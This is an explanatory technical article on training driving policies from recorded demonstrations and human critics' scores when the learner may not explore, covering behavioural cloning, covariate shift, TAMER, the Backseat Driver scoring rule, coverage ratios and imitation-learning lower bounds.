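# Learning from scored demonstrations when the learner may not explore

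## The problem: recorded actions, human scores and no trial and error

Learning from scored demonstrations trains a machine to act using a record of one person's actions and a second person's score for each action, both collected in advance. Lane-keeping is the usual example. One person drives a car, and another scores the steering from bad to good, moment by moment. A neural network must then learn from camera images how to keep the car near the centre of its lane, but it may not steer until training is over. Beck, Littman and Papakipos (2019) posed the problem in this form in *ReNeg and Backseat Driver*. They worried that a car learning by trial and error would probably drive off the road, whereas a human can swerve on purpose and stay on it.

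The person who drives is the demonstrator, the person who scores is the critic, and the network in training is the learner. (In much of reinforcement learning "critic" means a second neural network. Here it means a human.)

### States, actions and scores

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. A state $s$ is the situation the learner must act in, here the camera image. An action $a$ is what it does, here a steering angle. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward $r(s,a)$ is a number attached to a single step, such as 1 for every second in the lane. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

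Three further quantities measure how good a state or an action is in the long run. The definitions are textbook ones, and Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the first two in this form:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi}(s')\big],$$

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

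$V$ is the expected total reward from a state when policy $\pi$ makes all the decisions. The action value $Q$ is the expected total after taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ from the next state $s'$ onwards. The advantage $A$ is $Q - V$. If a policy steers left half the time and straight half the time, and $Q$ is 10 for left and 6 for straight, then $V$ is 8 and the advantages are $+2$ for left and $-2$ for straight.

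The action value $Q^\pi$ depends on the policy $\pi$ that takes over after the action. A hard turn back towards the centre has a high $Q$ if the policy then straightens the wheel, and a low one if the policy holds the wheel over and crosses into the next lane. $Q^*$ is the action value when the best possible policy takes over.

None of these quantities appears in the data. The record is a set of triples $(s_i, a_i, f_i)$, each containing a state, the action the demonstrator took in it, and the critic's score $f_i$, usually between $-1$ and $1$. The demonstrator's behaviour is also a policy, written $\mu(a|s)$, but its probabilities are unknown. Beck and colleagues used an hour of driving, which gave about 21,000 scored images, including a mirrored copy of each original.

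### Copying the driver

The simplest thing to do with such a record is to ignore the scores and predict the action from the state. This is behavioural cloning, and it follows from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the parameters under which the observed data would have been most probable. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out the general argument. Treat the recorded pairs as independent. The probability of all $N$ demonstrated actions under a policy with parameters $\theta$ is then a product, and taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum to minimise:

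$$-\log \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi_\theta(a_i|s_i) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i|s_i).$$

For steering, suppose that the driver's angle equals the right angle plus Gaussian noise. The network outputs the mean $m_\theta(s)$ and the noise has a fixed spread $\sigma$:

$$\pi_\theta(a|s) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(a-m_\theta(s))^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

(The $\pi$ under the root is the ordinary number.) Putting this density into the sum gives

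$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \frac{(a_i-m_\theta(s_i))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\big(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\big) \right].$$

The second term does not contain $\theta$, so its gradient is zero. The factor $1/2\sigma^2$ scales every example equally, so it changes only the step size. This leaves the squared error, $\sum_i (a_i - m_\theta(s_i))^2$.

Each assumption has a drawback. Successive frames of a drive are not independent, as Santana points out. The spread $\sigma$ may also differ between examples, in which case each squared error keeps its own weight $1/2\sigma_i^2$. Weighted behavioural cloning makes use of such weights. Squared error is smallest at the average, so if the demonstrator, in the same state, once steered 10 degrees left (correctly) and once 10 degrees right (wrongly), the clone will steer straight ahead. The score $f$ does not appear in the loss, so the clone cannot use it to favour the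 left turn.

The method can work very well with good demonstrations. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at NVIDIA collected about 72 hours of human driving and used this squared error to train a network on it. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. But they did not train the network on human driving alone, and they said explicitly that doing so would have failed.

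### Drifting out of the lane

Supervised learning, which means predicting labels from examples, assumes that a prediction doesn't affect later inputs. This is true of filtering spam, where a mistake on one email doesn't change the next, but not of driving, because a steering mistake changes the car's position and therefore the next camera image.

Suppose the network holds a heading one degree off at 20 metres per second. The car moves about 35 centimetres sideways every second, so after three seconds it is a metre from the line the driver would have kept. If the driver stayed in the centre throughout, the record contains no image from that position and no example of steering back. The network has to extrapolate, and a bad output takes the car further out, where the data are even sparser. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the trained learner reaches is called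 covariate shift.

Pomerleau described this problem in 1990 in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, which covers ALVINN, a small network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. He addressed it by generating the missing states. From each camera image he computed 14 others, showing the view if the van were up to 1.25 metres to the side or turned by up to 6 degrees, and he used a simple steering model to calculate the angle that would bring it back. Bojarski and colleagues did much the same with two extra cameras and steering labels that would return the car to its place within two seconds.

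This works because road geometry determines, at least roughly, both the image and the correct steering. The match is rough because the NVIDIA transformation treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorts cars, poles and trees. A drone in a forest is a harder case. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, found that their pilots avoided trees early, so most of the recorded flight was straight, with trees off to the side. The trained controller came closer to trees than any pilot had, and then needed hard turns that were not in the data. Ross and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the divergence from the expert's controls can grow by as much as a factor of $T$ over a run of $T$ steps. They addressed the problem with DAgger, in which the learner flies and an expert labels the states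 it reaches.

Beck and colleagues wanted data from off-centre states without letting the learner drive, so their demonstrator drove badly on purpose and then recovered. The recordings covered those states, but they also contained actions that the learner should not copy. One can delete these actions, which wastes data, replace each with the right one, which turns out to be hard, or keep them and attach a score.

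### Scores, corrections and comparisons

Which algorithms apply depends on how people comment on behaviour. A score rates how good an action was. A correction shows what the actor should have done instead, either as a full replacement ("4 degrees left") or as an adjustment ("more to the left"). The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) also distinguishes feedback on how to improve from feedback on how well the robot did. A comparison indicates only which of two behaviours is better. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known experiment in which people watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. Comparisons on as little as 1% of the learner's actions were enough.

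An accurate correction is more informative than a score because it contains a target, so behavioural cloning can be applied directly with the corrected action in place of the recorded one. *Human-Actor Human-Critic* (Beck, 2020), a follow-up to the 2019 paper, illustrates the lost information by comparing a critic's full correction with its size alone. If the steering was wrong by 5 degrees and the direction is missing, there are two possible targets, one on each side of the recorded action. A score on a scale the critic chose may not even determine the size of the error.

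The case for scores is that people give corrections badly when they are not steering. Ross and colleagues found this when they recorded a pilot's joystick commands while the learner flew the drone. Pilots could easily choose left or right, but they struggled to judge how far to turn, and tended to turn too much, because they could not see the effect of their commands. They also had to react to the drone's movements, which added a delay. The team drew a line on the video to show roughly where each command would lead, and let pilots label recordings played at a third of the speed. Both changes helped, but they show how much extra support pilots needed to give usable corrections. A critic in a passenger seat is in the same position as those pilots. Judging quality also takes less skill than performing. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a sports coach who cannot match the athlete but still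 gives useful feedback.

*Interactive Imitation Learning in State-Space* (2020) disputes that scores are easy to give. It argues that scoring becomes ambiguous when several behaviours are all mediocre, and that non-experts find a relative adjustment easier than an exact label. Beck and colleagues had a similar difficulty. They considered a slider from $-1$ to $1$ but dropped it as unintuitive, because a car heading off the road that begins to turn back would need a jump from very bad to slightly good. Their critic instead turned a steering wheel in the direction the car should have gone further, and a formula converted the wheel angle into a score. Scores and rough corrections are therefore less distinct in practice than in their definitions. A direction and an approximate size seem easier to give than the exact action.

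### What the ban forbids

Under a strict ban on exploration, only the demonstrator acts in the environment until training ends, and the learner's outputs do not influence which states, actions or scores are recorded. The whole dataset could therefore be collected before the network is built.

People sometimes describe two looser arrangements in similar words. In the first, silent prediction, the learner runs alongside the human driver and computes what it would do, but its output is never used to steer. ALVINN came close to this. Its network trained for about five minutes while a person drove at 4 miles per hour, and steered only afterwards. Silent prediction can show where the learner and driver disagree, and a critic could score the learner's proposals, but no one can observe where a proposal would have led because the human is steering.

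In supervised driving, the learner acts while a human stands ready to take over. In Ross and colleagues' work with drones, pilots could take control or force an emergency landing, so the data covered only the part of the learner's behaviour that stayed within a safe region. Beck and colleagues also suggest a safety driver, but only for fine-tuning a policy that is already acceptably safe. Supervised driving lets the learner learn from the results of its own actions, which the strict ban on exploration rules out. From here on, "the ban on exploration" means the strict form.

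The rule against exploration is easy to break by accident. Beck and colleagues tested in a simulator and chose settings such as the learning rate by comparing how long the trained cars drove before a crash. On a real road, the learner would be acting in each of those tests, and choosing settings from the results would be a slow form of exploration. A simulator good enough to trust would remove the problem, because crashes in it do no harm. Levine and colleagues saw the popularity of simulators in robotics as a sign that learning from previously collected data does not work well enough, since many teams would not need to build simulators if it did.

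### Neighbouring problems and why their methods did not fit

Offline reinforcement learning also rules out exploration. It learns from a fixed dataset and appeals for the same reasons; *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, lists settings where exploration is expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible. However, its data usually include rewards and next states. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard form as transitions $(s, a, r, s')$ gathered by one or more unknown policies. An algorithm can use these to apply the recursion for $Q$ above and pass value backwards from later states to earlier ones. It cannot do this with a triple $(s,a,f)$, which has no reward or next state. The dataset that Beck defines also lacks the order of the frames, and its recordings stop at arbitrary points, so a sum of scores along a drive would depend on when the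 recording stopped. Any information the learner gets about long-term consequences must therefore already be included in the critic's score.

Interactive learning also uses human scores, but it allows trial and error. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) defines it as learning in which people give feedback while the robot executes its own behaviour, which keeps the training states close to those the robot will meet. Researchers have normally used scores this way. Zhang and colleagues tabulate five recent studies of evaluative feedback on tasks with complex inputs such as images, and all five needed a trainer present while the learner trained.

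Beck and colleagues found that none of the existing methods they reviewed fully suited this problem. DAgger needs the learner to act and make mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, still has to find a good policy for that reward, usually by exploring. COACH, an algorithm driven by human feedback, requires scores on the learner's current actions. Off-policy reinforcement learning can train on a demonstrator's actions, but its convergence results generally require the demonstrator to have a non-zero chance of taking every action in every state. Sane drivers don't meet this condition because there are some actions they would never take.

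Some of these objections are stronger than others. The ones against DAgger and COACH follow from the ban on exploration. The one against off-policy methods concerns convergence guarantees, and a method can be useful without them. In 2020 Beck conceded that batch reinforcement learning, an older name for offline reinforcement learning, was the closest fit. He rejected it as it stood because there was no reward function and because the batch method in question kept the learner near the recorded states, some of which the demonstrator had reached by driving badly on purpose.

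His own framework instead makes assumptions only about the critic, and none about how the demonstrator chose the actions. The action the critic has in mind should be close to the best one, with an error that grows with the distance between the recorded action and the best one.

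## What a human score on an action measures

If learning depends entirely on the critic's scores, it matters what they measure. For example, a car is half a metre right of the lane centre and drifting further right. The demonstrator steers 2 degrees left, but 6 degrees would have been best. The critic's score for that action could measure at least six different things.

| What the score measures | In symbols | Score for the 2-degree steer |
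|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | $r(s,a)$ | Positive, as long as the car is in its lane |
| Optimal action value | $Q^*(s,a)$ | Nearly as high as for 6 degrees, because an ideal driver would finish the correction a moment later |
| Advantage under the demonstrator's policy | $A^\mu(s,a)$ | Depends on what this driver usually does here and afterwards |
| Advantage over the learner's current policy | $A^\pi(s,a)$ | Positive if the learner would have gone straight, negative if it would have steered 6 degrees |
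| Distance from the right action | $-\lvert a-a^*\rvert$ | 4 degrees off |
| The critic's confidence | $1/2\sigma^2$ | Depends on how far the critic trusts 2 degrees as a label |

### Rewards or comments

If the scores were immediate rewards, they would be of little use here, because the record doesn't include the next states a learner would need to add them up over time. Picking the action with the highest immediate reward would be a mistake. A car at the edge of its lane and pointing outwards stays in the lane for another moment whether or not it steers back, so an immediate reward for staying in the lane would be the same either way.

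People do not seem to score this way. They mostly use praise to say "that was the correct step". Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and keep out of a garden. Each person saw 24 single steps, each by a supposedly different dog, and responded to each step on a scale from a mild shock ($-1$) to treats ($+1$). The researchers looked for positive cycles, which are loops that bring the dog back to its starting point with a net gain in reward. A dog that maximised reward would walk such a loop for ever and never enter the house. Of the 39 people, 36 created a positive cycle, with an average gain of 1.20 per lap. When 37 other people trained a single dog over eight simulated days, 24 of them also created one. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication,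 Not Reinforcements*, reached the same conclusion from three sets of experiments, one of which had people teach actual learning algorithms.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) represents a trainer's comment on an action in its simplest form, as a score of 1 if the action matches the policy the trainer has in mind and 0 if it does not. A learner can safely take the action that scores 1. It can also add the scores up over time, because the intended policy collects $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$ and any mismatch loses a term. This argument assumes that the scores never stop. If reaching the goal ends the task, a learner that adds up scores does better by circling to keep collecting them than by finishing.

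### TAMER and the optimal action value

TAMER, a framework that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, avoids the circling problem by not looking ahead. As Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, describe it, TAMER fits a function $\hat h(s,a)$ to the human scores by least squares and then takes the action with the highest predicted score:

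$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat h(s,a).$$

This makes sense only if the trainer has already taken each action's consequences into account. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) therefore notes that TAMER's scores can be thought of as samples of $Q^*$. TAMER also assumes that a score depends only on the state and the action, so the same action in the same state should get the same score whether the learner is a beginner or nearly perfect.

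If scores are samples of $Q^*$, a learner can compare actions within a state, but comparing them between states can mislead it. Suppose that in the lane centre $Q^*$ is 10 for going straight and 8 for a small wobble, while at the lane edge it is 4 for steering back and $-5$ for carrying on. The wobble scores twice as much as the best recovery. This doesn't affect a learner that picks the best action in each state, but one that copies high-scoring examples more strongly across the whole record will copy the wobble more strongly than the recovery. A positive score doesn't mean an action is right either, since the wobble is a mistake and still scores 8. Subtracting each state's optimal value makes scores comparable between states, but leaves the best action at zero and every other action negative.

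A harder problem is that $Q^*$ assumes the best possible driver takes over after the action. Picture a narrow gap between two lorries. Braking is worth 6 whoever is driving. Going through is worth 10 to an expert, but suppose the learner hits a lorry with probability $p$, at a value of $-50$. For the learner, going through is worth

$$10(1-p) - 50p = 10 - 60p,$$

which is less than 6 once $p$ exceeds 1 in 15. A critic who scores by $Q^*$ will still prefer the gap, and a learner that trusts the scores will drive into it. Nobody can measure $p$ without letting the learner drive.

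Beck and colleagues take their scores to represent $Q^*$ and acknowledge this danger, but they consider it minor. They argue that none of their recorded actions was both good and risky, and that steering back to the middle of the road is good for almost any policy. That seems fair for gentle lane-keeping but less convincing for sharp returns to the centre. A sharp return goes wrong if the driver doesn't straighten up in time, and their scoring rule favours quick returns over slow ones. One remedy would be to ask the critic to imagine an average driver taking over after each action. Accurate scores would then be action values for that driver, and a policy that always chose the highest-valued action would do at least as well as that driver.

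### Scores that depend on who is acting

MacGlashan and colleagues challenged TAMER's assumption and proposed that people score an action by how much it improves on what the learner usually does, which is roughly the advantage $A^\pi$. Their example has three actions, which can be given values of 0, 5 and 10. If the learner nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about $+5$, so a trainer who scores this way praises it. Once the learner nearly always takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about $-5$, and the trainer punishes it.

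To test whether people do this, the researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The instructions described the dog as already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a longer route, and a good dog took the shortest route around them. After every step, the person set a slider between $-50$ (shocks and scolding) and $50$ (praise and treats), where zero meant "do nothing".

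The dog made three trips. Its behaviour was fixed in advance, so the scores had no effect on it. On the third trip it always behaved like an alright dog. The groups differed only in what they had seen on the first two trips, and the researchers compared the scores they gave to the first step of the third trip.

| Group | First two trips | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | $+9.8$ | $+24$ |
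| Steady | Alright | $-18.3$ | $-23.5$ |
| Degrading | Good | $-10.8$ | $-18$ |

The improving group differed clearly from each of the other two ($p<0.01$), which did not differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues do not state how many people took part, and individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points. Still, one group praised the same step from the same square that the others criticized. Tiredness could explain why earlier studies found that trainers give less praise as training goes on, but it can't explain this result, because every group had watched the same number of trips.

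The results refute TAMER's assumption more clearly than they fit the advantage. If people scored the advantage, the degrading group should have given the lowest scores, and the steady group should have averaged about zero, because a dog that always takes the same route has an advantage of exactly zero on that route. Instead, the degrading group's scores were not the lowest, and the steady group averaged $-18.3$, which looks more like a comparison with the best route. Perhaps people compare an action with the ideal and then add some credit for improvement.

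TAMER can fail when scores shift like this. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, with many quick button presses totalling a large score. They then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it with a single press. That score was much lower than TAMER's estimate for staying, so it pulled the estimate below the one for moving, and the robot drove forward. In a separate simulation with scores equal to the advantage, 29% of TAMER's runs failed to improve in 100 attempts at the task. Shah and colleagues also found that TAMER had difficulty with such scores, although they note that its inventors expected it to cope with scores that change over time.

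### What changes when the critic never sees the learner

Under the ban on exploration, the critic finishes scoring before the learner has a policy worth judging, so the scores can't change as the learner improves. In the three-action example, a critic who gives the middle action $+5$ can't lower that score once the learner has moved on to the best action. Such a score can equal $A^\pi$ at no more than one moment in training. MacGlashan and colleagues say that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to give exact advantages, and that in practice trainers estimate its policy by watching it act. Here the critic can't make that estimate either, because there is no behavior to watch. This removes the usual justification for feeding the scores into COACH, their algorithm for learning from advantages.

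Fixed scores suit TAMER better. If the record contains both strong and weak praise for the same action, least squares averages them, and weak praise given late cannot overturn what the learner has already learned.

But the critic does watch the demonstrator. Ho and colleagues found that people closely track the ability of whoever they are training. Their ratings of the dog's ability correlated at 0.93 with the setting that controlled it. If critics treat the demonstrator the same way, they will score an ordinary recovery higher after ten minutes of swerving than after ten minutes of clean driving. They may not treat the demonstrator this way, since someone who drives badly on purpose isn't a pupil. Playing the clips in random order would be an easy precaution.

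Scores that depend on the demonstrator in this way would be closer to $A^\mu$, the advantage under the demonstrator's own policy. If the values of $A^\mu$ are accurate, a policy that takes the action with the highest $A^\mu$ in every state does at least as well as the demonstrator. That guarantees little when the demonstrator swerves on purpose. The score also reflects the demonstrator's next mistake, since steering back to the centre is worth less if the driver is about to swerve out on the other side. Beck and colleagues' scores can't be advantages of this kind, because advantages average zero over a policy's own actions in each state, and they gave all their recordings of optimal driving a score of 1.

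### Distance and confidence

If the score is a distance, it measures how far the recorded angle was from the best one, but not how much the error matters. Being 4 degrees off is harmless on a wide straight road but serious on a narrow bridge. Within a single state, two distances can be enough to find the best angle. If 2 degrees left is off by 4 and 9 degrees left is off by 3, the best angle is 6 degrees left. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, though, so the learner has to combine distances from similar states, which is itself a training problem.

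Beck and colleagues also suggest reading the size of a score as certainty, by treating it as the weight $1/2\sigma^2$ on each squared error. A score of 1 then means a variance of 0.5, and a score of 0.25 means a variance of 2. The learner can use positive scores to weight its examples, but only their relative sizes are believable. Steering in their simulator runs from $-1$ to $1$, or 50 degrees either way, so a variance of 0.5 would mean a typical error of about 35 degrees on the best examples. A variance can't produce a negative weight, so the extension to bad actions is an analogy and doesn't follow from the derivation. Confidence also differs from quality, since a critic can be completely sure that a steer was mediocre.

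### The Backseat Driver rule

Backseat Driver, the formula that Beck and colleagues applied to the critic's steering wheel, converts each turn of that wheel, the correction $c$, into a score using the demonstrated steering angle $a$:

$$f = \begin{cases} 1-|c| & \text{if } c \text{ and } a \text{ have the same sign, or } |c| \le \epsilon,\\ -|c| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They divide every correction by the largest one in the dataset, so $c$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is meant to allow an error of 5 degrees. The examples below assume that the largest correction was 50 degrees, so $\epsilon = 0.1$, and that the critic's corrections are exact.

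| Demonstrated angle | Best angle | Correction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° left | 6° left | 4° left ($\lvert c\rvert = 0.08$) | $0.92$ |
| 1° left | 21° left | 20° left ($\lvert c\rvert = 0.40$) | $0.60$ |
| 1° right | 21° left | 22° left ($\lvert c\rvert = 0.44$) | $-0.44$ |
| 12° left | 6° left | 6° right ($\lvert c\rvert = 0.12$) | $-0.12$ |
| 1° left | 46° left | 45° left ($\lvert c\rvert = 0.90$) | $0.10$ |

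The first row is the steer from the start of this section. A demanding critic with a slider might well have given it a negative score for being too small. A learner that moves away from actions with negative scores could then go the wrong way. If it currently steers 1 degree left, moving away from 2 degrees means steering less. The rule avoids this by giving any steer in the right direction a score of at least zero, provided the critic wants more of it.

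The jump appears between the second and third rows, where the demonstrated angle changes by only 2 degrees but crosses zero, and the score falls by 1.04. With a slider, the critic would have had to make that jump by hand, but with the wheel the critic's hand can move smoothly because the formula produces the jump.

The scores in the last two rows are harder to defend. Steering left was correct in both, but the driver who turned 6 degrees too far gets $-0.12$, while the driver who turned 45 degrees too little gets $+0.10$. The score records first whether the driver turned the correct way without overshooting, and only then by how much. It therefore doesn't measure distance from the right action, even though the critic supplied something close to that distance.

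Because each correction is divided by the largest one in the dataset, a single panicked turn of the critic's wheel can change every score. If the largest correction had been 20 degrees, the steer in the first row would have scored 0.80 instead of 0.92, and keeping $\epsilon$ at 0.1 would allow corrections of only up to 2 degrees.

### Delay, bias and noise

MacGlashan and colleagues cite a delay of about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds between an event and a trainer's response to it, during which a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 4 to 16 metres. Beck and colleagues kept about two frames per second, so a late score can be attached to the next frame or even the one after. Their rule has no term for delay, and its jump when the signs differ makes delay more harmful. Suppose a driver finishes a recovery to the left and correctly straightens up by steering slightly right. A critic who is half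 a second behind may still be holding the wheel 10 degrees left. The signs then differ, so the correct action gets $-0.2$ instead of the nearly 1 a prompt critic would have given it.

TAMER deals with delay by spreading each score over recent actions, according to how likely each one was to have prompted it. Poole and Lee report that Deep TAMER, a neural-network version that learned an Atari bowling game, worked well when delays were assumed to be spread evenly between 0.28 and 4 seconds, but did far worse with a differently shaped distribution. A critic who scores recordings can more simply slow the playback. At a third of normal speed, a reaction time of 0.8 seconds corresponds to less than 0.3 seconds of driving.

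Poole and Lee report that human scores also lean positive. If this raises every score by the same amount, the order of actions within a state doesn't change, but some bad actions get positive scores. A method that copies actions with positive scores and avoids those with negative scores will then copy some bad actions.

Ho and colleagues' first experiment showed a less obvious bias. Only 17 of the 39 people scored steps mainly by whether they were correct. Another 17 scored the kind of square the dog was on, and would praise a dog for staying on the path even as it walked away from the house. Someone who scored driving this way would mark a car down for being near the edge of the lane even while the driver was steering it back, so deliberate recoveries would get some of the worst scores.

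Scores also contain ordinary noise. Ho and colleagues found that even among people who judged correctness, some used more of the scale than others, so a 0.5 from one critic may not equal a 0.5 from another. Most of these findings come from virtual dogs and simple games, and the effects could well differ in size for a critic watching real traffic. With a fixed recording, the same critic can score the same clips twice, a week apart, and the differences give an estimate of the noise. This won't catch a habit that the critic repeats both times, such as judging the car's position instead of its steering.

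## Coverage: what the recorded actions can reveal

Even a critic with no delay, bias or noise can score only the actions the demonstrator took, but the learner has to choose among all possible actions, including those the demonstrator never tried.

### Two worlds with the same record

A simple example has one state and three actions: $-1$ (left), $0$ (straight on) and $+1$ (right). The demonstrator only tried action $-1$, and the critic gave it a score of $-1$. Beck and colleagues discuss nearly the same case, with continuous steering and $+1$ as the best action. But the record alone doesn't identify the best action, because it fits at least two worlds with different best actions.

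| Action | Score in world A | Score in world B |
|---|---|---|
| $-1$ (recorded) | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| $0$ | $+1$ | $-1$ |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ |

The record is identical in both worlds, so a training method that uses only the record returns the same policy in both. Suppose this policy picks $0$ with probability $p$ and $+1$ with probability $q$. Its expected score is $2p-1$ in world A and $2q-1$ in world B. Since $p+q$ is at most 1, these scores add up to at most zero, so in at least one world the policy averages zero or less, while the right action would score 1. Choosing $0$ or $+1$ with equal probability averages zero in both worlds, and no method can guarantee more.

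More recordings of $-1$ would not help identify the right action, however many were added, and neither would a bigger network or a different loss function. That requires an assumption from outside the record. For example, if someone knows that the opposite of a bad turn is always good, they can rule out world A and choose $+1$. Any method that confidently picks one of the untried actions relies on an assumption of this kind, whether stated or not.

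### What a bad score rules out

If one of two actions is right, a bad score for one shows that the other is right. If there are ten actions, a bad score for one leaves nine candidates and raises the chance of guessing the best action only from 10% to about 11%. The critic would have to reject nine actions to identify the best one, while a single top score would be enough. Good scores are therefore far more informative than bad ones when there are many actions.

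With continuous steering, the learner can infer nothing about 12.1 degrees left from a bad score at 12 degrees unless scores change gradually. If they change by at most $L$ per degree, every angle within $1/L$ degrees of one scored $-1$ must have a negative score, and any angle worth $+1$ must be at least $2/L$ degrees away. When $L$ is 0.2, that distance is 10 degrees. On a wheel that turns 50 degrees either way, at least 80 of the 100 degrees could therefore still contain an angle worth $+1$.

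Even that much depends on knowing $L$, and the Backseat Driver rule has no useful $L$ for steering angles near zero, because its score can jump as the angle crosses zero. A bad score there may rule out little more than the exact angle that received it.

### Covering one policy or all of them

The demonstrator can avoid the problem by trying more actions, and theorists measure how far a record goes in this direction with a ratio. Write $d^\pi(s,a)$ for how often policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, and $d^\mu(s,a)$ for the same frequency under the demonstrator. Then

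$$C(\pi) = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^\mu(s,a)}$$

is small if the demonstrator often did whatever $\pi$ would do, and infinite if $\pi$ does something the demonstrator never did. In the three-action example, suppose the demonstrator had gone left half the time and straight on half the time. The policy "always straight" would have a ratio of $1/0.5 = 2$, and "always right" an infinite one.

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) describes two requirements that use such ratios. Single-policy coverage means that the data include what one good policy would do, which supports the claim that the learner will do roughly as well as that policy. All-policy coverage means that the data include what every candidate policy would do. This supports the stronger claim that the learner will come close to the best candidate, because no candidate can look good merely through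 lack of testing. Cao and colleagues prove a regret bound (a limit on how far the learner falls short) under each condition for language models, where the next state is the text so far plus the new word. The single-policy result also needs pessimism, which means treating barely tested actions as worse than their estimates.

No driver can provide all-policy coverage, because some candidate policies leave the road. Single-policy coverage is the realistic aim, but the demonstrator's probabilities are unknown, so nobody can check it by computing the ratio.

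By this measure, a record of an excellent driver covers that driver perfectly, with a ratio of exactly 1, but policies trained to imitate the driver still drift out of their lanes.

### Why perfect demonstrations are not enough

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) explains how bad the drift can get. In its setting, an expert demonstrator always acts well, and the expert's action is a smooth function of the state. The learner receives $n$ recorded runs of $H$ steps each. It doesn't know how the system responds to actions, and it has no further contact with the expert or the environment.

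Older theory was more reassuring. The factor of $T$ that Ross and colleagues cited in their drone work belongs to a family of results in which errors grow no faster than a power of the number of steps. These results assume that the learner can usually match the expert's action exactly. A learner can do this when it chooses between words or chess moves, but a network that outputs a steering angle may get within a hundredth of a degree of the expert's angle and still never match it exactly.

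The proof of the new result is a two-worlds argument, but the worlds differ in how the system responds to an error. The state has two coordinates. In the region that matters, the expert's runs stay on the second coordinate, and both worlds look the same there. A learner that copies the expert on those runs still has to respond somehow to an error in the first coordinate. Call the strength of its response $a$. With one choice of their parameters, every step multiplies the error by

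$$1.5 + a \ \text{ in world 1}, \qquad -0.875 + a \ \text{ in world 2}.$$

The error shrinks only if this factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, which requires $a$ to be between $-2.5$ and $-0.5$ in world 1 and between $-0.125$ and $1.875$ in world 2. These ranges don't overlap, so any response the learner adopts makes errors grow in at least one world. The expert never made an error in that coordinate, so the record doesn't show which world is real. To ensure the learner makes a first error, Simchowitz and colleagues add a second region where the right action is too complicated to learn exactly from $n$ runs.

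The main results depend on whether the system is stable, which here means that the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the error the learner can achieve on the expert's own states. This error shrinks as $n$ grows. The table omits constant factors, and the two lower bounds grow only up to a ceiling.

| Assumptions | Error when the learner acts |
|---|---|
| The system is stable with or without the expert; the learner's policy is smooth, and any randomness in it is the same in every state | At least $1.05^H \varepsilon_n$ in the worst case |
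| The system is stable under the expert's control but perhaps not otherwise; any learner at all | At least $2^H \varepsilon_n$ in the worst case |
| The system is stable under the expert's control; policies are smooth and deterministic; the expert's states are well spread | At most $H$ times the error on the expert's states, plus a term for data near the edge |

$1.05^H$ is about 130 over 100 steps, while $2^H$ is about a million over only 20. The lower bounds apply to every training method, including offline reinforcement learning that is given the cost function. Scores wouldn't help in the first case either, because the expert's cost there is always zero, so a critic who graded by cost would give every recorded action the same top score in both worlds.

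A car that points out of its lane doesn't come back by itself, so the second row fits it better than the first. But the doubling is a worst case, drawn from a family of systems with many dimensions, whereas a fixed heading error moves a car sideways at a steady speed, so the rates probably don't carry over to lane-keeping. The reasoning still applies, because recordings of flawless driving don't show how the car behaves after a mistake.

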